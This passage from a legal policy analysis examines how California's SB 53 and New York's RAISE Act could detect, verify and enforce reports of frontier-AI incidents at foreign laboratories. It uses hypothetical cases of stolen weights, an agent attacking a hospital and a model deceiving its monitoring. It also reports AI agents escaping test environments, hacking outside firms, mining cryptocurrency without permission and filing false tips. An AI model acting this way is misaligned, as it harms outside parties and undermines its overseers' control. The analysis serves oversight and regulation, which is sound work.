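The rule can even stop a state from collecting a penalty elsewhere in the United States. In *Wisconsin v. Pelican Insurance Co.* (1888), Wisconsin had won a judgment against a Louisiana insurer for not filing a required statement of its business with a state officer. The US Supreme Court refused to hear Wisconsin's suit to collect the judgment because it was for a penalty. Later decisions narrowed the reasoning but left states some ability to refuse to enforce each other's penalties. Nevada's supreme court did so in 2011, when the California city of Oakland tried to collect civil fines from a billboard company.

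The attorney general would therefore look first for assets in the United States. A foreign laboratory might have a bank account in San Francisco, shares in a Californian subsidiary or money due from customers in New York. The subsidiary's own bank account would not be the laboratory's asset, because the subsidiary is a separate company. As far as the facts of the test case show, the laboratory has none of these assets, and a fine of at most $1 million would not pay for much litigation abroad.

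A state that wins a judgment against a foreign defendant may still have trouble collecting it. Missouri sued China over the Covid-19 pandemic, and a federal appeals court held that immunity barred most of the state's claims but not the claim that China had hoarded protective equipment. China did not defend the case, and in March 2025 a federal judge awarded Missouri about $24 billion. The state then had to look for Chinese property that American law would let it seize.

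A state may have a better chance of collecting a fine by waiting than by asking a foreign court to enforce it. A money judgment lasts twenty years in New York and ten in California, where it can be renewed. If a laboratory ignored a fine, the state could try to collect when the laboratory later opened an office or signed up its first customers in the United States. The state still couldn't enforce the fine if the court had lacked jurisdiction over the laboratory when it gave judgment, because opening an office later doesn't cure that defect.

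## How a state agency could learn of an incident abroad

The attorney general can sue over a missing report only after the state learns of a reportable incident. Neither law gives its agency the power to inspect laboratories, at home or abroad, so the agency has to hear about a foreign incident from someone else. The people who know the most about the incident often have little reason to tell an American state about it.

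### The developer's own report

The developer can usually give the fullest account of an incident, but it may not be the first to notice one. In Event A, the laboratory might notice an unusual file transfer within hours, or it might never learn that somebody copied the weights. In Event B, the hospital's technicians would see machines failing before the laboratory connected the failures with its agent. Event C could stay hidden longest, because the model is deceiving the monitoring meant to catch it.

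Both states' deadlines depend on what the developer knows, so the time before it notices an incident doesn't count toward them. A case from July 2026 gives some idea of how long that can be. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

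The false tip hurt nobody and was aimed at the police rather than at Anthropic's own controls or monitoring, so it was probably not a critical safety incident. But if a developer took 60 days to notice a reportable incident, its report could reach California 75 days after the event, or New York 63 days after it, and still be on time. Anthropic is also a fairly favourable example, because it is an American company and disclosed the episode itself. Some delays are longer. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Newsom wrote that AI agents had worked to hack other companies, "in some instances undetected for months".

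A foreign laboratory that owes no report can still send one. The California Legislature encouraged frontier developers to report incidents involving foundation models below the computing threshold, but New York's act has no matching clause. Neither law mentions or forbids voluntary reports from developers it does not cover. For instance, the laboratory in the test case might want to warn Americans after Event A if it thought the thief planned to attack a power company in California.

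The laboratory would also have reasons to keep quiet. Its report could reach the US federal government, and a state's lawyers might later cite the report as a sign that the laboratory accepted the law's authority. The laboratory's home country may also have a blocking statute, a law that forbids giving information to another country's authorities without permission. Even without these worries, few companies report incidents voluntarily. A Stanford University group that tracks AI companies' transparency studied 13 companies and found that only three regularly reported incidents, according to the news site CalMatters.

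A large foreign developer covered by one of the laws must also send the agency summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Such a summary could describe a model that deceives its monitors, even if the deception doesn't qualify as a critical safety incident. But on the default schedule, the summary of an assessment finished on 2 January might not reach the agency until the end of March.

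### Tips from the public

Cal OES takes reports from developers and the public through the same online portal. The portal's web page belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which the Governor of California (2026) described in August as the state's hub for cyber threat intelligence. Neither the page nor SB 53 limits "members of the public" to Californians. A nurse at the hospital in Event B could therefore file a report, perhaps before the laboratory had finished its investigation.

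The nurse's report would probably contain little that Cal OES could use. SB 53 requires the reporting mechanism to cover the reasons an event qualifies as a critical safety incident. The nurse would know the date and the injuries, but she could not know how much computing power went into the model, or even that a model was involved. From the ward, Event B might look like an ordinary computer failure. She would also have to know that Cal OES exists, and the hospital is much more likely to call the local police.

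If she did file a report, Cal OES would not have to read it. Each agency *must* review incident reports from developers but only *may* review those from the public. The difference has a practical basis, since a form that anyone can use will attract mistakes, jokes and spam, and could also attract false reports from AI agents. The Philadelphia tip was marked as spam, reasonably given its contents, but a filter that catches such messages could also catch a true report in broken English from an unfamiliar hospital.

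Ziosi and colleagues list the handling of incident information among the early choices California must make in implementing SB 53. Cal OES could prioritise tips that name a developer or attach technical records. That would save time, but it would favour companies and researchers over the people who were hurt.

Organisations that follow AI companies closely can write better tips. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported an allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for "loss of control" dangers. The group could check this because OpenAI's commitment was public. The laboratory in the test case has no customers and may have published nothing, so a watchdog would have little to check.

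### Employees

An employee may know about an incident within hours and have documents to prove it. SB 53's whistleblower protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague who can deal with the problem, but not reports to Cal OES. An employee who wrote to Cal OES would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports to government agencies about violations of law but not about dangers that break no law. An employee is therefore safer reporting to the attorney general, who may pass the report to Cal OES.

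Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed which employees qualify for protection. An engineer who works abroad for the laboratory in the test case probably has no protection under California law anyway, and could face dismissal or prosecution at home. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions of its own.

### Companies that see traces

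Businesses in California or New York may come across evidence of a foreign incident. Neither law requires them to report it unless the incident involved one of their own frontier models.

Suppose the thief in Event A rents servers in San Jose to run the stolen weights. The cloud company can see how much computing power the customer uses, who pays for it and where the network traffic goes. It may not know that the customer is running a frontier model, let alone a stolen one. It would also hesitate to search the customer's files on suspicion alone, since businesses pay cloud companies partly for privacy.

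If the hospital in Event B hired a security company from New York, the company's investigators might learn more by examining the break-in. They could notice commands arriving faster than a person could type them, which would suggest an AI agent but not show who trained the model. Their contract would probably forbid them to tell the New York office anything without the hospital's permission.

A rival laboratory may be better at recognising a model from its behaviour, and it could hear about a theft from a new employee who used to work at the foreign laboratory. But it could be sued over an accusation based on gossip, and an accusation based on secrets the employee brought from the foreign laboratory could get both the employee and the rival laboratory into trouble.

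Victims have a stronger motive to report an incident. The OpenAI agents that broke out of their test in July 2026 hacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53. In such a hack, the victim has records of the intrusion and the developer has records of what its agents did, so a full account needs both. If a foreign laboratory's agents hacked a company in San Francisco, the victim's records might be all that Cal OES could get. The company might still prefer to call the FBI instead, or say nothing to avoid alarming its customers.

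According to a statute on the legal site CounselStack, California's Cybersecurity Integration Center must produce an AI cybersecurity collaboration playbook by 1 January 2027. The playbook could make it easier for cloud and security companies to report incidents by specifying whom to contact, what to send and how the centre will protect their customers' information. SB 53 would still not require those companies to send anything.

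### An incident in a research paper

An agency might also learn of a foreign incident from what the developer publishes. *Let It Flow*, a December 2025 technical report by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, introduces ROME, an AI agent that writes software and carries out other tasks on computers. During ROME's training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged activity from the team's servers. The agent had opened an unauthorised connection to a computer outside the network, which could have let an outsider in. It had also used the team's computing power to mine cryptocurrency without being asked to.

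An official who read only the report's abstract would have missed the incident. The abstract describes the team's "built-in verification of safety, security, and validity", and the incident appears much later, in a section on safety training data. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) cites a Forbes article dated 11 March 2026, titled *Alibaba's AI agent mined crypto without permission*. An agency that relied on that article would have learned of the incident more than two months after the team published its report, and even longer after the incident itself.

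Neither state could have required a report. SB 53 did not apply until January 2026, and New York's act has yet to take effect. Even if both laws had been in force, ROME would almost certainly have fallen below their threshold of 10^26 training operations. The team compares it with "larger models exceeding 100B parameters", which implies that ROME has fewer than 100 billion weights. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word), so a model with 100 billion weights would need about 170 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Alibaba reported using about 36 trillion for Qwen3, the family of models on which the team based ROME. ROME also uses only some of its weights for each token, which further reduces the number of operations.

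If ROME had been large enough, the RAISE Act would probably have applied to it, because its makers released it openly and New Yorkers could download it. But the incident would still have had to fit one of the four definitions. There is no sign that anybody was hurt, and the stolen computing time was presumably worth far less than $1 billion, so the only remaining possibility was deception. The outside connection got around the team's network controls, but a model can evade a control without deceiving anyone. The team would also have had to conclude that the episode showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A careful lawyer could therefore reasonably have advised against filing.

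ROME's developers told the public more than either state would have required them to report to its agency. Other developers also disclose more than they have to. OpenAI published a series of "misalignment reports" in September 2026, including one titled *Unauthorized communication via temporary file hosting services*. In November the Governor of California cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Many of these were probably not reportable under SB 53, so company publications and the press were likely important sources for the state.

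Publications are a poor substitute for a warning, because the developer chooses what to publish and when. A research team may be proud of discovering that its model misbehaved and want other researchers to learn from it, but a company whose model weights have just been stolen gains much less by announcing the theft. Papers are therefore more likely to reveal something like Event C than Event A. Still, either agency could assign someone to read foreign laboratories' technical reports in full, in the original language, at little cost.

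### Other governments

A national government may learn of a foreign incident through intelligence, diplomacy or its own testing before either state does. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require any government to tell the states, and they couldn't, because a state can't give orders to a federal agency under the US Constitution and has no authority over foreign governments. A duty to do so would have to come from federal law, the other country's law, or an agreement.

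If the laboratory in the test case were Chinese, the most useful channel might be one between the U.S. and Chinese national governments. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) reported that the United States had announced regular talks on AI and a channel for AI incidents. If China reported Event B through that channel, federal officials could tell Cal OES, but they might worry that China would stop sharing such information if it spread to state agencies. They could also classify the information, which would prevent most state employees from seeing it.

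Warnings might also come through the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, whose signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reported that six countries and ten companies had signed. The signatories include OpenAI and Anthropic but not the United States or China, so an alert about a foreign laboratory could reach two companies in San Francisco without reaching the state government. SB 53 would not require either company to forward the alert, because the incident would involve another developer's model.

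The European Union's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, receives incident reports under the EU's AI Act. The act's confidentiality rules allow but do not require the European Commission to share confidential information with regulators in other countries if they have an arrangement to protect it. Cal OES or the New York office would first need to negotiate such an arrangement, or persuade the federal government to include the agency in one.

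The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, learn about models mainly by testing them. The British institute published an account of the July test in which Claude attacked real targets, so state officials could read it. The American centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. Such tests can show that a foreign model is easy to misuse or likely to deceive people, but they rarely reveal that someone has stolen its weights or that it once escaped from its developer's servers. Neither state's law gives its agency a right to unpublished results from these bodies.

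Personal contacts may matter more than any of these arrangements. California's Government Code gives the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security seats at the Cybersecurity Integration Center, whose page hosts the AI portal. A federal official who hears about Event A and is free to discuss it therefore already has a state contact to tell. The RAISE Act does not set up a similar link for the New York office, but the office could build one.

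If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, which includes an opt-in for state attorneys general, states could gain a legal right to some of the information they would otherwise depend on goodwill to get. That would help with foreign companies that sell models in the United States, but probably not with the laboratory in the test case.

### Where a report goes next

News that reaches one state may not reach the other. Under SB 53, Cal OES and the attorney general may send incident reports to the California Legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", but they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The list does not include other states or foreign governments, and "appropriate state agencies" most naturally means California's own. A court might not treat the list as complete, but a cautious official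 would probably send a report to the federal government and ask officials there to pass it on.

New York's office can share reports more freely. The act published by the New York State Senate lets it send them to "other governmental entities at their discretion" and does not limit these to American ones. If a foreign developer with customers in New York reported that its agent had disrupted a hospital in another country, the office could warn both Cal OES and that country's health ministry. It could also share summaries of developers' internal risk assessments, which SB 53's list does not include.

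Both states exempt incident reports from public records requests, but the exemptions differ slightly. California's also covers reports from protected employees, while New York's also covers reports that the office sends to another government body. New York can't change the records law of another state or country, however. A copy in a federal agency's files would fall under the federal Freedom of Information Act, which has its own exemptions, such as one for trade secrets. A foreign developer considering a voluntary report might want to know where it could end up before filing.

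Secrecy probably makes developers more willing to report, and it keeps details of security weaknesses away from attackers. But it also prevents outsiders from noticing a missing report. The nurse in Event B could not check whether the laboratory had told Cal OES about her hospital, so she would not know that her account was the only one.

The public will have to rely on the anonymised annual reports. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, gives 1 January 2027 as the first deadline and shows no report filed. Neither that entry nor the portal's page gives the number of incident reports Cal OES has received. SB 53 also requires the attorney general to publish an annual summary of reports from protected employees, starting on 1 January 2027.

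These summaries may undercount the incidents reported to the agencies, because they cover incidents that the agency has *reviewed*, and a public tip that nobody opened would not have to appear. Incidents may also appear late. If Cal OES reviewed a foreign incident on 5 January 2027, just after finishing its first report, the public might not see it in the totals until January 2028. CalMatters noted that anonymity will keep readers from learning which models were involved. Readers may not learn which incidents happened abroad either, because developers don't have to give a location.

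New York's annual report, due from January 2028, must include the incidents the office has reviewed and any other information it considers "relevant to frontier model safety". The report could therefore describe a case like ROME's, including the developer's name and the country, even though nobody had to report it.

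## How an agency could check a report from abroad

Suppose a technician at the foreign hospital in Event B sends Cal OES a tip saying that an AI agent from a named laboratory shut down the hospital's systems and that three patients were injured. SB 53 lets Cal OES review the tip but provides no way to verify it. The same is true of the New York office under the RAISE Act.

The event is a critical safety incident involving loss of control only if all of these are true:

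- the model took more than 10^26 operations to train;
- the model came from the named laboratory;
- the laboratory had lost control of it;
- a patient suffered a bodily injury;
- the loss of control caused that injury.

If an agency were 80% sure of each of the five points, and the points were independent, it would be only about 33% sure of all of them (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The technician can help the agency check the injuries and perhaps the agent's behaviour, but he knows nothing about how the laboratory trained its model.

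### Estimating the size of a training run

An outsider can estimate training compute as 6 × weights × tokens, the rule of thumb applied to ROME in the previous section. About two of the six operations (a multiplication and an addition) run the model, and the other four work out how to adjust the weights. If a model uses only some of its weights for any one token, only those "active" weights count.

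DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 37 billion active weights, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is about a thirtieth of the threshold. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public databases on AI models, lists almost the same figure, 3.4 × 10^24. An agency with a tip about DeepSeek-V3 could end its check there, since the model would fall outside both laws even if the true figure were ten times the estimate.

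Many developers publish neither number. Epoch AI then compares the model's scores on standard tests with those of models whose training compute it knows. When Epoch AI tried this method on models with known figures, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. If an estimate of 8 × 10^25 were off by the average factor, the true figure could be as low as 3.6 × 10^25 or as high as 1.8 × 10^26, so an agency couldn't tell whether the law applied. The method can also overestimate compute when a developer has trained its model on the answers of a stronger rival. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that such training can cut the computing power a company needs several-fold.

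Outsiders disagree even about well-known American models. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, reported that analysts placed recent models from OpenAI and xAI above the threshold. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's GPT-5 below it, at 6.6 × 10^25, but labels that figure speculative.

### Foreign models near the threshold

Epoch AI's list of the largest training runs, from about mid-2025, has no estimate above 10^26 for a model from outside the United States. Its highest estimate for a Chinese model is 3.6 × 10^25, for GLM-4-Plus, and the largest listed models from the French company Mistral and the Saudi company Aramco are smaller. A later Epoch AI table puts Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba released in September 2025, at 1.5 × 10^25 and again labels the estimate "speculative".

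Those figures are old for a fast-moving field. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, so a company that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations could plausibly train one above the threshold a year later.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, probably hasn't passed the threshold of 10^26 operations. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the model's weights, lists 104 billion active weights out of 2.8 trillion. At that size, training would take about 160 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, more than four times the 36 trillion that Alibaba reported for Qwen3. This estimate is uncertain because reinforcement learning counts too. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, reports that Moonshot AI trained nine "teacher" models and then combined their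 abilities in K3. Neither law makes clear whether the computing power used to train the teachers counts toward the final model.

K3 still beat every closed model on a web programming leaderboard, according to genaiassembling. A foreign model can therefore be among the best in the world at writing software, and presumably capable of serious damage, without either state requiring anyone to report it.

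The most likely foreign candidate may be a model that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was training in August. Entrepreneur Asia Pacific's *From TikTok to Frontier AI* repeated a Financial Times report that the model could have as many as 10 trillion weights, though Reuters could not verify this. If it does have 10 trillion, and uses the same share of them for each token as K3 does, it has about 370 billion active weights. Training it on 36 trillion tokens would then take 8 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold, while 50 trillion tokens would take 1.1 × 10^26. So whether it is a frontier model could depend on the number of training tokens, which only ByteDance knows.

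### Why an unreleased model is harder

The laboratory in the test case uses its model only internally, so outsiders can't test the model or download its weights. The laboratory may never have published a paper about it, either. Even with K3, outsiders had to wait for the technical report to learn the number of active weights. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* noted that Moonshot AI did not disclose that number at launch.

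An agency could try to estimate the computation used to train a model from the laboratory's computers. Suppose the laboratory has 50,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, and uses 40% of that capacity. Together the chips do 2 × 10^19 operations a second, so a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations would take about 174 days. The agency would need to know the number of chips, how much of their capacity the laboratory used, and whether it used all of them for one model over that whole period.

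Public evidence gives rough answers to the first of these. Epoch AI tracks data centres through satellite images and building permits. Its *Geopolitics of AI* page also lists estimates of chip imports from customs data, and a November 2026 report that puts the capacity of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7% of that of the world's largest. But a photograph of a building doesn't show what the computers inside are doing. Epoch AI estimated that only about 10% of OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for work such as experiments and generating data. If a foreign laboratory's machines did 10^27 operations in a year and the same share went to final runs, those runs would total 10^26 operations, and two equal runs would each fall well below the threshold.

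Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* found that job advertisements can show which chips a Chinese laboratory wants to work with. They don't show how much computing power the laboratory has. Even one page of its own training records would be more useful to an agency than all of this evidence.

### Evidence of stolen weights

In Event A, an agency might receive a file that somebody claims to have stolen from the laboratory. An examiner could count the weights in the file, which would give one of the two numbers needed for the compute estimate. To confirm where the weights came from, the examiner would have to compare them with the original. The quickest way is to compare *hashes*, short codes that a computer calculates from a file's contents. If the hashes match, the files are almost certainly identical.

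Changing a single weight changes the hash, so a copy that the thief has retrained would fail this test. An expert with both files could still see that most of the weights were nearly the same, but the agency doesn't have the original, and the laboratory may not want to provide even a hash. A match also wouldn't prove that an intruder took the weights, because the laboratory might have given them to a business partner.

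Matching outputs are weaker evidence, because a model can be trained to answer like another one without anybody copying its weights. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training on the outputs of its Claude models. Two models may therefore make the same odd mistakes because both were trained on a third model's outputs. Matching outputs are stronger evidence if the laboratory trained its model in advance to give a secret answer to a meaningless question. A developer collecting the model's outputs for training would be unlikely to ask that question, so a suspect model that gives the secret answer probably contains the laboratory's weights.

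Network records can show that a lot of data left the laboratory. K3's weights take up about half a byte each, so the whole model fills roughly 1.4 terabytes. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about three hours. A transfer of that size to an unknown server at night is suspicious, but if the data was encrypted, the records won't show whether it was the model or an ordinary backup. A thief could also make the transfer harder to notice by spreading it over 60 days, at about 23 gigabytes a day.

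Even a proven theft is not reportable until someone is hurt, so the agency would also need evidence that the attacker used the stolen copy and not another model. The best evidence would probably come from the attacker's server, if the police could seize it before the attacker wiped it.

### Evidence of lost control and injury

The hospital in Event B has logs that don't depend on the laboratory's honesty. They can show when the agent connected, which accounts it used, what it changed and which internet addresses it came from. If those addresses belong to the laboratory and another victim recorded the same pattern that day, the case against the laboratory is fairly strong. Many organisations delete logs after a few weeks, so an official who takes the tip seriously should first ask the hospital to keep them.

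To tell whether the laboratory had lost control of the agent, an examiner would need the instructions the laboratory gave the agent and any record of the laboratory's attempts to stop it. The logs alone can't show this, because they might look the same if an employee had told the agent to attack the hospital, or if an outsider had broken into the laboratory's servers and carried out the attack.

The link to an injury can be just as difficult to prove. In September 2020 criminals disabled computers at the university hospital in Düsseldorf, Germany. An ambulance had to take a seriously ill woman to another city instead, and she died. Prosecutors investigated whether the attackers had caused her death but concluded they couldn't prove it, because she might have died anyway. They had local witnesses, local medical records and the power to compel evidence. Cal OES would have to ask a foreign hospital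 to share patients' records, and privacy law there might forbid it.

A ventilator that stopped one minute after the agent cut its connection would make a much easier case. An injury to a healthy visitor would too, since no illness could explain it.

### Evidence of deception

Only the deception category can cover an event with no victim, and such an event may leave no evidence outside the laboratory. In Event C, the laboratory has the monitoring logs, the model's written reasoning and the plan for any test under way. It also has the risk assessment an agency would need to judge whether the deception materially increased a catastrophic risk. An employee could leak some of this, but an outsider can't collect it independently.

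If the laboratory later released the model, researchers could test whether it tends to deceive its monitors. Evidence that it does would make an employee's account more believable, but wouldn't show that the model had deceived the laboratory on the date in question. The researchers would also probably have designed their test to elicit deception, and both laws exclude deception elicited that way.

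A laboratory that wanted to cooperate without handing over its logs could immediately send the agency a hash of them. If an examiner saw the logs a year later, the hash would show whether anyone had altered them since then. It couldn't show that the logs were accurate to begin with, and a model that hides its actions may have left gaps in them.

### What officials can demand

Neither agency can inspect a laboratory, so both have to ask for records. The New York office can write to the contacts that large developers name when they register, but the act published by the New York State Senate doesn't expressly require them to reply. A developer that lies in its reply risks breaking the act's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The act also requires developers to keep, for five years, the unredacted versions of the safety documents they publish, but it has no similar rule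 for incident logs.

General law gives state officials more power to investigate. In California, the head of a state department, including the attorney general, can issue a subpoena (an order to hand over documents or testify) when investigating matters within the department's jurisdiction. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court held that departments can use this power before the state files a lawsuit, if the demand is not too vague and is reasonably relevant to an inquiry the department may make. Cal OES is part of the governor's office, so it is less clear that its director has this power, but Cal OES could ask the attorney general for help.

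New York's attorney general can issue subpoenas when investigating repeated or persistent illegality in business. With the governor's approval, the attorney general can also inquire into matters of public safety. That power fits an AI incident better because a single event is enough to use it. The superintendent of financial services also has subpoena powers, but the legislature wrote them mainly for supervising banks, insurers and other financial businesses. A developer could dispute whether they extend to the RAISE Act, which is part of the General Business Law.

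If the recipient of a subpoena refuses to comply, the state has to ask a court to enforce it. The court needs jurisdiction over the recipient, as it does in a lawsuit over a fine, so the laboratory in the test case can ignore a subpoena from either state. State officials can't travel there to investigate either, because officially gathering evidence in another country without its permission infringes its sovereignty.

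A U.S. court can order a company with enough business in the United States to produce documents it keeps abroad. In 1983, a federal appeals court upheld a subpoena to Marc Rich & Co., a Swiss commodities trader, for documents in Switzerland because the company controlled them and was subject to the court's jurisdiction. The trial judge fined the company $50,000 for each day it refused to comply. Swiss authorities then seized the documents to stop them from leaving the country.

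Some useful records may already be in the state. If the thief in Event A rented servers in San Jose, California's attorney general could demand the customer's name and payment records from the cloud company. The state would normally need a search warrant for the files stored on the servers. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 federal law, can also require an American cloud company to produce data it stores abroad. That could help if the foreign laboratory used an American provider's servers in its own country.

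Prosecutors can ask other governments for evidence under mutual legal assistance treaties, usually through the US Department of Justice. These treaties mostly cover crimes, and failing to report an incident under SB 53 or the RAISE Act is only a civil violation. If the agent in Event B had also broken into a Fresno hospital's computers, prosecutors could ask for evidence of a computer crime, though the answer might take months.

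### Blocking statutes

A laboratory may be willing to answer but legally unable to. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organisations and individuals in China to give foreign judicial or law enforcement authorities any data stored in China, unless the Chinese authorities approve. The article covers even an ordinary server log, because it isn't limited to secret or important data. The authorities can fine a company that breaks the rule up to 1 million yuan, or 5 million if the consequences are serious, and can suspend its business.

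If the laboratory in the test case were Chinese, Article 36 would clearly cover a demand from California's attorney general. It is less clear whether it would cover a report to Cal OES, which collects safety information and does not prosecute. But SB 53 allows Cal OES to pass reports to other state agencies, so a cautious lawyer would advise the laboratory to ask permission before reporting. Article 36 sets no deadline for an answer, so New York's 72-hour deadline, and perhaps California's 15-day deadline, could pass while the laboratory waited.

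Like China, France has a blocking statute, which dates from 1968. Two French aircraft makers relied on it after a crash in Iowa. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. U.S. District Court* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that such a statute doesn't take away an American court's power to order a company before it to produce evidence, though judges weigh the other country's interests when deciding whether to do so. A Chinese laboratory with customers in California could therefore be penalized in China for handing over its logs and in the United States for withholding them. New York's act lets developers redact published documents to comply with "any federal or state law" but does not mention foreign law.

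### Checking at home, and what auditors could add

American developers are hard to check too. Asharq Al-Awsat's *ByteDance Reportedly Targets Mega AI Model that Could Match Mythos Scale* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI don't disclose how many weights their leading models have. Epoch AI lists the training compute of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro as unknown, although anyone can buy access to both models and test them.

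Both laws also let developers redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity, among other things. Suppose an American developer publishes an assessment that rates the risk from its models as low, but redacts several examples of deception that its monitoring missed. An agency that read only the published version could underestimate that risk. For a foreign laboratory, the agency might not have even a redacted assessment.

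California has considered making outside checks routine. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits of some AI systems, Singer and Phillips-Robins note, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill. Two other California bills deal with the auditors themselves:

- **SB 813** would create a state commission to write standards for AI audits, including audits of whether a model complies with state law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a staff analysis from July, explains that the bill would take effect only if AB 1405 became law too.
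- **AB 1405** would make auditors enrol with the state before carrying out any audit that a state statute requires. They would have to keep their records for ten years, and could not take a job with a client within a year of auditing it.

Neither bill requires developers to hire an auditor. According to the July analysis, California had not yet enacted a requirement for independent AI audits.

The most useful provision for incidents abroad is in AB 1405. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an auditor could disclose a client's confidential information without the client's permission in response to a subpoena or an official inquiry from a state regulator. If a foreign laboratory let a Californian auditor examine its incident logs as part of a required audit, the state might get them from the auditor even if the laboratory refused to provide them. The laboratory's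 lawyers would foresee this, however, and neither bill would require a laboratory with no business in California to let an auditor in.

An auditor would also need far more access than a tip or a public report provides. The July analysis quotes an Anthropic proposal that would let independent evaluators see a developer's unredacted risk report, use its most capable models and get reasonable answers to their questions. The proposal would forbid evaluators to disclose proprietary details such as a model's size. That restriction makes commercial sense, but an agency needs the size to estimate whether the model is a frontier model, so any audit rule should let evaluators tell the state whether a model was trained with more than 10^26 operations.

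The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed AB 1405 partly because AI auditing still lacked common standards and enough resources. Ziosi and colleagues also think California needs a stronger system for evaluating AI. One of their co-authors, Michael Chen, now works at Cal OES, so the agency has at least some of the expertise it would need.

### A scale of confidence

An agency will often have to act before it knows whether a report is true. It could grade the evidence on a scale like this one, which uses Event B as the example:

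| Level | What the agency has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Uncorroborated tip | One person's account, without records | The technician's message |
| 2. Plausible account | Public facts that fit the account | A local newspaper reports a computer failure at the hospital that day |
| 3. Corroborated harm | Original records from an independent source | The hospital's logs and a doctor's statement |
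| 4. Probable source | Technical evidence pointing to one laboratory's model | Traffic from the laboratory's servers, matched at a second victim |
| 5. Developer's confirmation | A written account from the laboratory | The laboratory admits that its agent escaped |
| 6. Forensic confirmation | Independent examination of the original records on both sides | Examiners match the agent's own logs to the hospital's |

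The agency should grade each element separately, because one strong piece of evidence can make the whole report look better supported than it is. In Event B, the claim of injuries might reach level 3 within a week while the claim that the laboratory lost control stayed at level 1. The agency might never have more than a rough estimate of the model's size. Event A could reach level 4 if police found the weights on an attacker's server, but Event C would probably stay at level 1 until the laboratory or one of its employees produced records.

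The level an agency needs depends on the decision. Asking the hospital to preserve its logs is sensible at level 1, because little effort is wasted if the tip is false. At level 3, Cal OES could reasonably alert federal officials and suggest that California hospitals look for the same pattern of intrusion, without naming the laboratory. An attorney general who wants a fine should normally wait for level 5 or 6, because the state would have to prove every element in court against a company that knows far more about the incident.

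## How other reporting laws reach foreign events, and what the states could adopt

Drug companies, carmakers and banks already have to tell American regulators about some events in other countries, and the European Union has a similar rule for AI developers. Like California and New York, these regulators needed a way to learn about dangers abroad without having inspectors there.

### Four duties to report foreign events

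| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Link to the jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug rule (21 CFR 314.80) | A patient's reaction that is both serious and unexpected | 15 calendar days after the company first receives the information | The company has an approved US application for the drug |
| US vehicle rule (49 CFR part 579) | A decision by the manufacturer or a foreign government to hold a safety recall or similar campaign abroad | 5 working days after the manufacturer's decision or the government's written notice | An identical or "substantially similar" vehicle is on sale in the United States |
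| New York cybersecurity rule (23 NYCRR 500.17) | A serious cybersecurity incident at the firm, an affiliate or a service provider | 72 hours after the firm determines that it happened | The firm has, or needs, a New York financial licence |
| EU AI Act (Article 55) | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a code of practice | The developer puts the model on the EU market |

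**Drugs.** The rule in eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* requires a company to review safety information from any source, "foreign or domestic", including unpublished scientific papers. The company must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about reactions that are both serious and unexpected. A reaction is serious if, for example, it kills the patient or leads to a hospital stay, and unexpected if the American label doesn't list it. If a patient buys and takes a drug in Japan and suffers liver necrosis, the company must tell the FDA if the label warns only of hepatitis.

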